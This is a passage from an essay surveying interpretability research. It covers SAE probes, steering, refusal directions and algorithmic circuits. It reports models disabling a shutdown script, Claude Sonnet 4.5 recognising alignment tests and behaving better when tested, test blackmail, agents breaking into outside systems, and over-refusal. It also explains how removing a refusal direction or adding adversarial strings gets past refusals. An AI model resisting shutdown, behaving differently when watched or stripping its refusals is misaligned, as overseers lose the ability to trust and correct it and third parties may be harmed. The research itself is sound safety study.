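| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.048 | 0.039 |

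The original SAE's reconstructions lowered the probe's performance over 25 times as much on unfamiliar prompts as on new prompts of a familiar kind. A safety monitor has to work on unfamiliar prompts, and researchers could not have predicted this larger drop from the average reconstruction error on ordinary text.

The result does not show what went wrong. The SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts. Or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The latents may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. The cause matters for improving SAEs, but anyone who only needs a detector can use the linear probe.

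The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE revealed a flaw in the data, and fixing it also helped the linear probe. In an early version, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team, who might never have noticed the problem without an SAE, removed this and similar differences.

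However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that they could detect such patterns without an SAE, for example by looking at the texts on which a linear probe was most active. They looked for conditions that favour SAE probes, testing scarce data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples and unfamiliar test data, but SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines in any of these. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", but the advantage disappeared each time they improved the baseline. Weak baselines are an easy mistake to make because researchers who want a method to succeed have little reason to keep improving the alternatives.

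Google DeepMind's team does cite one comparison, though, by Nguyen and colleagues, in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers than simpler probes for personal information in a text, such as names and addresses. But the SAE did worse when the data was only in English. A company could reasonably choose the SAE for multilingual text and a simpler probe for English, so results on its own kind of data would be more useful to it than a single verdict on SAEs.

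Most of these results fit a distinction Nanda draws in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody would have thought of when researchers don't know what is happening in a model. For example, two students studying made-up facts found latents for names a model does and doesn't recognise. But steering vectors and linear probes do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

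### Steering and the AxBench dispute

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model work a concept such as baseball into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (*c*), follows the instruction (*i*) and is fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

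score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that repeats "baseball" endlessly gets a 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs, and that telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best by far. Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They suspected that the SAEs had done badly because of how researchers had chosen and labelled the latents. The original test used existing labels from the website Neuronpedia and one steering strength for every latent.

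Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They chose a separate steering strength for each latent and scored it on answers not used to make that choice. SAE steering then did about as well on several sites as *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, had done in the original study. It nearly matched prompting on whether the answer included the concept, but prompting still had a higher overall score.

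This is good evidence that the original test underestimated SAEs, but it is weaker evidence that they match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatically generated label, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

The new method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of an SAE. Someone with thousands of tagged posts could make a steering vector directly from them, so the fairest test would compare the chosen latent with that vector.

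The dispute is still open. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) argues that researchers still choose latents for steering badly because they rely mainly on statistical links between latents and behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves doubt that steering will replace prompting. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is useful mainly in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label describes what the latent does.

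They also suggest that prompting is in one sense an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions. But that doesn't give users a reason to prefer a worse method. It would be better to look for tasks where instructions fail. One may be making a model less suspicious that it is being tested, since telling it that the conversation is real could make it more suspicious.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

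In the case described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and steering raised its measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. Better tests might have solved the problem, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Jack Lindsey's team instead computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests.

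SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although Google DeepMind's team says it would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such steering easier. The team could not think of any other method it would expect to beat steering here. So the case supports working with a model's internals, and starting with the simplest way of doing so.

The 8% is hard to interpret because the two prompts may differ in more than one way. Suppose the vector is

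*v* = *t* + *g*

where *t* represents the belief that this is a test and *g* represents a tendency to be on one's best behaviour. Subtracting *v* removes both. If Sonnet would have behaved just as well with real users, removing *g* could still make it misbehave, and the 8% would be a product of the steering. The team does not think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check.

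Checking is difficult because the same result can have different explanations. Lindsey found that many vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. These vectors may have suppressed only the words, while the model still suspected a test and behaved accordingly. Or they may have removed the suspicion, and the vectors that led to blackmail may have done so by adding something else.

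Researchers could separate these two explanations by applying the same vector in situations where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If steering works only by removing suspicion, misbehaviour should change little. If it rises just as much, the vector is probably causing it directly. Researchers could also apply random vectors of the same size to measure how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model at all.

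### Shutdown resistance

In another case that Google DeepMind's team describes, researchers did not need to examine the model's internals. A model solves maths problems on a computer, requesting them one at a time. The instructions warn that the computer will shut down if the model requests another problem before finishing them all. The model can see the shutdown script, and some models disable it, sometimes even when the prompt says "please let us shut you down". This looks like an AI protecting itself.

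The team studied this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying complicated interpretability methods to such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers began by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions, since a shutdown would stop it from finishing the problems, and it sometimes prioritised the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time.

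A model's written reasoning can be misleading, so it was important to test the hypothesis drawn from it by changing the prompt. The hypothesis correctly predicted the effect of the change. This is strong evidence against a determined drive for self-preservation, which should have survived a clearer instruction. It does not rule out a weak preference for finishing the task that a sufficiently explicit prompt can override.

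The explanation also doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind's team speculates that models specialised for coding may treat a script they can disable as a puzzle to solve. Simple methods have left this question open, and more complicated ones might help answer it, but outsiders can't examine these models' internals.

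### What a fair comparison includes

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now named Coefficient Giving, issued a call for proposals in technical AI safety, the *TAIS RFP* (2025). The call invites projects that apply *white-box* methods, which use a model's internals, to practical goals. Applicants must compare the strongest white-box methods for their task with the strongest *black-box* methods, which use only inputs and outputs.

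The right baseline for a probe that monitors a model while it runs depends on how many labelled examples researchers have. If they have plenty, they should compare the probe with a copy of the model fine-tuned as a classifier on the same examples. If labels are scarce, a model with a good prompt may be a fairer baseline.

Open Philanthropy also points out that a probe that performs worse than another method can still be useful alongside it. Suppose a text classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and a probe catches 70%. If they make their mistakes independently, together they miss 3% (0.1 × 0.3). If the probe catches only requests that the classifier also catches, adding it catches no more harmful requests and may raise more false alarms. The two percentages alone don't show which case applies, so researchers should also report how well the methods perform together. They should also report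 how much computation each method needs, because a linear probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, while a second language model has to process the whole conversation.

When a simple baseline does well on a task, the task was easier than it seemed, so earlier success on it is weaker evidence for a complicated method. It also suggests that fewer tasks need that method. For example, researchers used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. This looked like a practical success, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

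### When a proxy drifts from its goal

The most common objection to proxy tasks is *Goodhart's law*, that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. A team that spends a year raising its score on one set of lies may learn very little about deception beyond that set. A proxy can also become less reliable as models change. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post expects prefilling to work less well on future models, which may detect that they did not write the prefilled text. If so, the method will be less useful when it matters most than today's results suggest.

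The team accepts this danger and advises researchers to keep looking for cases where doing well on the proxy wouldn't mean progress toward the goal, and to test their methods on different kinds of data. This will catch some failures, but it depends on researchers thinking of the right ones to look for. The real goal concerns models that nobody can test yet, so a proxy might stop being a good measure of it without any visible sign.

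The alignment tests were a proxy for how Sonnet 4.5 would behave with real users, and the model recognised them as tests. A misalignment rate of 0% is implausibly good, so it looks suspicious. If recognising the tests had only lowered the rate from 8% to 5%, people might well have taken the drop for progress.

### Usefulness without understanding

In the essay introduced earlier, yogesh objects that usefulness and understanding are separate standards, and that a field that tries to apply both will end up applying only usefulness. It is much easier to see that a score has improved than that people have learned something about a model. Interpretability methods also require more resources than black-box methods. The surviving projects would therefore be the ones that beat a baseline, whether or not they taught anyone anything. He thinks researchers should commit either to understanding models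 or to improving the score.

Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as blinded audits do. Another example is Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The base model could also reconsider if someone else wrote "Wait", so perhaps it mainly lacked the ability to tell when to reconsider.

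To test this, they had the base model write the answers. The reasoning model decided when the base model should go back, and they used a steering vector to make it do so. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The result supports their explanation whether or not their method of comparing the models was better than others, so they did not need to beat a baseline.

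This reply shows that proxy tasks and understanding are compatible. It does less to answer the worry about which projects survive, because the team also believes that most facts about today's models have little direct value for safety. The team thinks such work is usually most useful for showing which methods are effective. For example, it values the discovery of latents for familiar names more as evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected things than for what the discovery taught people about made-up facts. Claims about methods need baselines, so people who share this view would hold most projects to the standard that yogesh fears.

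### Methods that have not won yet

A new method may also do worse than older ones at first because people have had less time to improve it. One commenter on the team's post argues that this way of choosing projects would have discouraged Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity without an application in mind, though its members disagree about how many. But it thinks the field already has too much of this work, because researchers enjoy it most.

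Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives more recent examples of unpopular ideas that succeeded. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and reinforcement learning was unfashionable until 2022. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a whole field. But many other ideas stayed unpopular because they were no good, and the examples don't help us tell whether a method that loses to simpler ones is one of those.

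Smith and colleagues find it extremely hard to tell whether the flaws of SAEs are fundamental or fixable. They recommend picking one known flaw, working out its cause and checking whether a change removes the flaw. A method can make measurable progress this way even if it still performs worse than the alternatives, and such progress is better evidence of promise than a smaller reconstruction error.

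Potts also argues that interpretability has improved AI systems. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 built the best image classifier of its time with the help of a new way of showing what a classifier responds to. More recently, research on induction, the copying of earlier patterns in a text, led to better designs for *state space models*, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Some of his other examples count only under a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis of how networks behave. Few people doubt that such analysis helps, but it is less clear whether circuits, SAEs and similar methods help enough to justify the extra work.

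Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he still had no example of interpretability succeeding in this area. He discusses how OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or found the responsible activations.

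The audit of Sonnet 4.5, made public later that year, is probably the best candidate since then. It also fits what Potts says he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would rely on large teams testing its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

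## Do refusal and jailbreaks count as catastrophic-risk research?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and jailbreaks get models to comply anyway. Many interpretability researchers study refusal, partly because it is easy to measure. Others doubt that this work is very relevant to catastrophic risk. Part of the disagreement is about the word "relevant", which can mean at least three things.

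A behaviour can be dangerous in itself. If a model knows how to make a biological weapon, a failure to refuse could kill many people. A behaviour can also resemble a dangerous one that researchers can't study yet. For example, researchers might learn something about a future model that breaks a rule against sabotaging its developer by studying a model that breaks a rule against helping criminals. Finally, a behaviour can be a good test case for a method that researchers will need elsewhere, even if the behaviour is harmless, as sentiment in film reviews is.

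Each of these arguments can fail. Other safeguards might stop the harm even if the model doesn't refuse. The two behaviours might look alike but have different causes. And a method that works on refusal might not work on the behaviour people need it for.

### Robustly useful settings

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to avoid relying on any one argument of this kind. It advises researchers who are exploring without a fixed task to start in a *robustly useful setting*, meaning one that looks worthwhile from several perspectives. Such a setting often resembles future systems in some important way, and is likely to produce interesting behaviour and good proxy tasks. The team admits that the idea is fuzzy and subjective. Its examples include:

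- how reasoning models work out their answers, where standard techniques often break down because the models choose their words partly at random
- deception, cheating and other worrying behaviour in models that people already use
- whether models have goals, beliefs or intentions
- how models make decisions that involve many factors
- what models learn during fine-tuning

The list leaves out toy models and model organisms, which the team holds to a higher standard. The team also prefers neglected settings, because the first people to investigate a new behaviour usually make the easiest discoveries.

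Refusal is not on the list either. A jailbreak of a widely used model might count as worrying real-world behaviour, but refusal is no longer neglected. The team does think refusal is useful for testing methods. For instance, researchers could test a technique for extracting secrets on a model that refuses to share harmful knowledge it has. Another project began with a vague question about what the "assistant" character in a chat model is. The researchers found a direction that seemed to represent this character. This gave them a specific hypothesis to test, that keeping the model's activations high along this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

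### The refusal direction

Much of the current research builds on a result from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a direction that they claimed controls whether the model refuses.

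They tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by removing it while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but without the direction they refused much less often and gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

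A reply without a phrase like "I'm sorry" might still be useless, so the team also had a second model judge whether the replies to harmful instructions were unsafe. They then checked for side effects and found that removing the direction made little difference to most models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths. But scores on a test of truthfulness consistently fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. This test covers subjects such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

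The direction was not always necessary for refusal. In another test, when Llama 2 models also had their standard written safety instructions, removing the direction got past refusal on only 4% to 23% of the requests.

The result means that someone with access to a model's weights can suppress most of its refusals. Arditi and colleagues argued that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They presented the result as evidence that safety training is fragile, which they thought policymakers should know, and as a practical success for interpretability. The last argument is about methods, so it would hold even if refusals did not matter.

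"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" cautions that its finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. It presents the result as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find such a direction. It also leaves open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or something with no simple name.

### More than one direction

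In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for other directions with the same effects. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

They found *cones* of such directions. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. For example, two basic directions at right angles form a cone that covers the quarter of a plane between them. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five basic directions, though larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly.

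Having many directions does not prove that a model has many mechanisms, since removing one direction might also disable the others. Suppose *r* and *v* are two directions of length one at right angles, so *r* · *v* = 0. Removing *v* from an activation *x* does not change how far *x* extends along *r*:

*r* · (*x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*) = *r* · *x*

But this is true only where the removal happens. Later layers compute with the changed activation, and the team found that removing one refusal direction often weakened the other in those layers. So they searched for directions that left each other nearly unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this stricter condition and still affected refusal more than random directions. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, removing at least four of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

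There are two reasons for caution. The team trained all its directions to reproduce the same sample answers, generated with the help of the original direction, so the search might have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal. An algorithm that looks for directions with a large effect can also find ones that the model doesn't normally use, as in the patching illusion. The team partly addressed the second concern by finding text that weakened one of the new directions and got past some refusals, which shows that the direction responds to input and isn't just a product of editing activations. But another algorithm designed that text to weaken the direction, so ordinary requests may not affect it in the same way.

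Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined a wider range of refusals. Besides harmful requests, models decline requests that are incomplete, require abilities they lack, or treat them as human. The team found a direction for each of 11 categories. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

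Yet steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Stronger steering made it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. This pattern may arise because the categories shared a core of SAE latents and each also had some of its own.

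Removing the direction for harmful requests mostly stopped the models from refusing such requests, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar ones. Adding directions had not revealed this difference. A direction can therefore be sufficient to cause refusal in general without being necessary for every kind of refusal.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal experiment and found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. But when the model wrongly refused harmless requests, its activations resembled those for requests it accepted, so the direction does not explain these mistakes. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single refusal direction in the models it tested. Results from many models support the claim that one direction can strongly affect refusal, but not the claim that refusal depends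 on only one direction.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could answer a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

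When the models accepted a harmful request, their activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the answer began, they resembled those for other accepted requests. When the models wrongly refused a harmless request, their activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for other refused requests at the second. This suggests that the models represent harm first and a decision about refusal slightly later.

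The team then tested the two directions by steering a model while asking it whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harm direction tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement, since merely making the model refuse would not produce it.

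This separation helps explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on how it represented harm.

Arditi and colleagues had traced part of such a process in a small Qwen model. Adding a specially designed string of text to harmful requests strongly weakened the refusal direction, but random text of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful request, but shifted to the string when it was present. The experiment covered one string and one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

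In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave a similar explanation for why the linear probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks. In his account, the model still recognised harm, but the jailbreaks stopped that recognition from leading to a refusal. A probe that reads the recognition directly can therefore still work.

If a jailbreak prevents a model from recognising harm, developers may need more or better safety data. If the model recognises the harm but complies anyway, they need to repair the connection between recognition and refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because the model complies in both. The researchers tried to tell them apart with a probe, but withdrew the attempt because their evidence was only correlational.

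Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from a model's representation of harm. It matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But Nanda warns that it is hard to measure how well such monitors will work in practice. People have had far more opportunity to attack refusals than probes, so tests on existing jailbreaks may overstate how well probes work.

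A model may refuse a request for a reason people don't expect. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, planned to compare a successful jailbreak with an unsuccessful one, expecting the two to differ only slightly inside the model. Instead, the diagram for the unsuccessful attempt suggested that the model had refused for some reason other than recognising a request about bombs. This was not apparent from the refusal itself. Refusal can therefore be useful for testing a method, whether or not the particular jailbreak matters.

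### Is it only a content policy?

A model that answers a forbidden question is doing what its user asked, against its developer's wishes, but it is not pursuing a goal of its own. On this view, researchers who study refusal learn how well companies can enforce their content policies, but little about models that deceive people or resist correction. Some of those policies have no connection to catastrophe. For example, Joad and colleagues' refusal categories include requests for professional advice and questions that assume the model has a body.

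Refusal experiments also tend to test single replies. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, could cause harm through actions that each look innocent. It might look up an employee's name, write an ordinary email and then use the reply to get into an account. Even if the model refuses when someone describes the whole plan at the start, it might not stop halfway through a plan it made itself.

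A third problem is that many people already work on refusal, so another study of it is likely to add less than a study of something new. The topic's popularity can also mislead newcomers into thinking that AI safety is mostly about making chatbots harmless.

These are good objections to treating every study of refusal as safety research, but they don't rule out the whole subject. The objection about content policy is weak when the request is for help with a biological weapon, because the victims would be harmed just as much if the model was only following instructions. The objection about single replies could also be a reason to study refusal in agents.

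### What the funder asked for

Open Philanthropy took a position between the two sides in its 2025 call for proposals. It starred "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" as one of its favourite subjects, but required proposals to concern *competent violations*, in which a model effectively pursues a harmful goal over several steps or in varied situations. Much jailbreak research would not meet this condition. Misunderstanding an instruction or making something up does not count, because the funder expected such mistakes to become rarer as models improve, whereas competent violations could get worse.

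It also favoured work on agents, since a series of actions is clearer evidence of a goal than a single answer. It favoured behaviour that developers had plainly tried to prevent, and rules they had trained into the model rather than written in the prompt. It gave more weight to models that misbehave when nobody wants them to than to models that follow a user's harmful instructions. The hypothetical cases below show how these criteria apply in combination.

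| Case | Competent pursuit of a harmful goal? | Did someone request the harm? | Fit with the criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files | No | No | Outside them |
| A jailbroken chatbot answers one forbidden question | Little evidence from one answer | Yes | Weak |
| A jailbroken agent plans and commits a fraud | Yes | Yes | Eligible |
| An agent hides its failed tests from its supervisor and keeps up the lie under questioning | Yes | No | Strong |

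The funder's star therefore does not support all jailbreak research. Most of the refusal experiments described above record whether a model gives a forbidden answer, which is the weak case in the table. However, in the same call, the funder also invited interpretability research on why some jailbreaks work better than others and which features contribute most to refusal. Under a separate area on how models make decisions, the funder asked why some harmful requests get past refusals more easily than others, and what makes a model refuse partway through an answer.

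### Refusal as a trained rule

The strongest argument from resemblance is that refusal is a rule developers chose and worked hard to train, so when a model breaks it, researchers learn something about how reliably training can instil rules. In another starred area, Open Philanthropy listed "never help users make a bomb" and "never deliberately sabotage your developer" as examples of rules that researchers had failed to make models follow consistently. Researchers can test the bomb rule today with a list of requests. The sabotage rule is much harder to test, because a model disposed to break it might do so only when nobody was checking.

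How far results on refusal apply to sabotage depends on how the model follows each rule. It may be able to recognise a forbidden request from its subject and wording, but sabotage has no such subject, and sabotaged code could look almost the same as an honest mistake. Making a model better at recognising requests about bombs might therefore do nothing to prevent sabotage. A method that strengthens the connection between recognising a violation and declining to commit it would have a better chance, so Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two is useful beyond jailbreaks.

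Misuse gives a more direct reason to study refusal, because it can cause a catastrophe even if the model has no goals of its own. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues thought a successful attack on a chat assistant would have only modest consequences, but they expected the consequences to become more serious as models became able to act in the world.

Refusals can also make it harder to measure how dangerous a model is. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million led by the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether researchers can gain fine-grained control over refusal, partly to test what models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators may use a version of a model without its safety training, but it can still refuse some questions. If a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions but refuses a random 30 of the 100, it will get only about 56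 right, and evaluators will underestimate how dangerous it is.

This gives the refusal direction a practical use even if it is not the only one. Evaluators need an intervention that removes refusals without making the model less capable, because damaging the model's knowledge would defeat the purpose of the test. They could check this on harmless questions that the model often refuses by mistake, and compare the intervention with fine-tuning, which can also remove refusals.

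### Refusals and agents in 2026

By 2026, developers were relying on refusals as one of the safeguards for models they rated as dangerous in cybersecurity or biology. This strengthens the case that failures to refuse are dangerous in themselves, at least for those models and subjects. It gives less support to research on why a small open model declines an incomplete question. It also doesn't show that the model's own refusals are the most important safeguard. If a separate classifier blocks a request before the model answers, suppressing or strengthening a direction inside the model would not change what the user sees.

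Break-ins by AI agents in the same year support the sceptics. During cybersecurity tests, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. The testers had given them hacking exercises, but no user had made a harmful request, so better refusal would not, by itself, have addressed the problem.

The incidents fit Open Philanthropy's preference for competent misbehaviour that nobody requested, and they suggest a way to extend research on refusal. Researchers could give an agent an authorised hacking exercise and a simulated opportunity to attack an unauthorised target, with both requiring similar commands. They could check whether the model's representation of harm becomes more active before the unauthorised attack. If it does and the agent attacks anyway, the failure would resemble jailbreaks in which a model represents the request as harmful but does not refuse.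 If it stays inactive, a monitor based on users' harmful requests would probably miss the attack, and researchers would need another signal, such as a representation of what the agent is permitted to do.

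## Do circuits for algorithmic tasks in small models count as catastrophic-risk research?

A network that adds two numbers is not dangerous, and addition has little in common with deceiving people or sabotaging a developer. Research on such networks therefore counts as work on catastrophic risk only if it produces methods, or standards for judging methods, that people will later need for dangerous models.

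### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind most language models, to add numbers that wrap around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions.

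The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions held out of training. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The network had evidently learned a general method instead of just memorizing answers, and the team worked out the method from the weights.

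The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It then finds the angle for the sum using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. With *k* = 1, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next answer up about −2.

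The team checked this explanation in several ways:

- The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.
- Of the 512 neurons in the network's MLP, 433 had over 85% of their variation explained by a simple formula using only one of the five values of *k*.
- Removing any of the five from the output made the network's *loss*, the measure of error used in training, much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.
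- The output layer reads mainly from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. When the team removed these directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

Few explanations of any network have this much support. The indirect-object circuit, for instance, leaves the MLPs unexplained.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They measured the network's performance with only the five circles and with those circles removed. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before accuracy on new questions jumped. This is the paper's main link to safety, because large models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and a measure that changed earlier could provide a warning. However, the team chose the five circles by looking at the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when a jump will happen, so the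 result explains a sudden change afterwards but does not yet give advance warning of one.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks on addition that wraps around at 59. Both learned to add perfectly. One used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every token equally, and that network used a different method, the Pizza.

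The Clock has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can use the line to work out the sum. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

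The two methods give slightly different scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, although the network wasn't using the Clock. An explanation can therefore fit most of a network's output and still describe the wrong algorithm.

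The team then trained many more networks with different widths and strengths of attention. Networks with strong attention used the Clock, those with weak attention used the Pizza, and the switch between them was sharp. But of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles at all, and the share fell to 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work. These percentages may not apply to ordinary networks, because the team had deliberately weakened the attention in many of those it trained. Still, they show that understanding one network well reveals little about others trained on the same task.

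*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general description that might cover several of these cases. Multiplication has a similar history. Networks that multiply with wrap-around seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to researchers' use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

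For example, if numbers wrap around at 7, then 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, a network can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the same as 8 after wrapping around. Mathematicians have long known this trick, so researchers knew which tool to try. For most of what a language model does, nobody has an equivalent theory.

### Tasks with clean answers

Critics such as Casper accept that the explanation of modular addition is thorough but object to the choice of task. Anyone who knows trigonometry could have guessed a mechanism and then checked for it. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program, and the failures that matter most in advanced models probably won't have such simple causes. If researchers practise only on problems with known solutions, they avoid the hardest step, finding the right hypothesis. The bias towards easy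 problems is stronger here than in studies of language models, because the researchers choose the training data as well as the behaviour.

The amount of work is a second problem. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits. When researchers have replaced parts of larger language models with their explanations of those parts, the models have often performed no better than far smaller ones, even though the researchers picked parts that were easy to explain.

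Google DeepMind's interpretability team holds work on very small language models, including GPT-2 small, to the same higher standard as work on toy models. It wants each such project to have a convincing North Star and proxy task.

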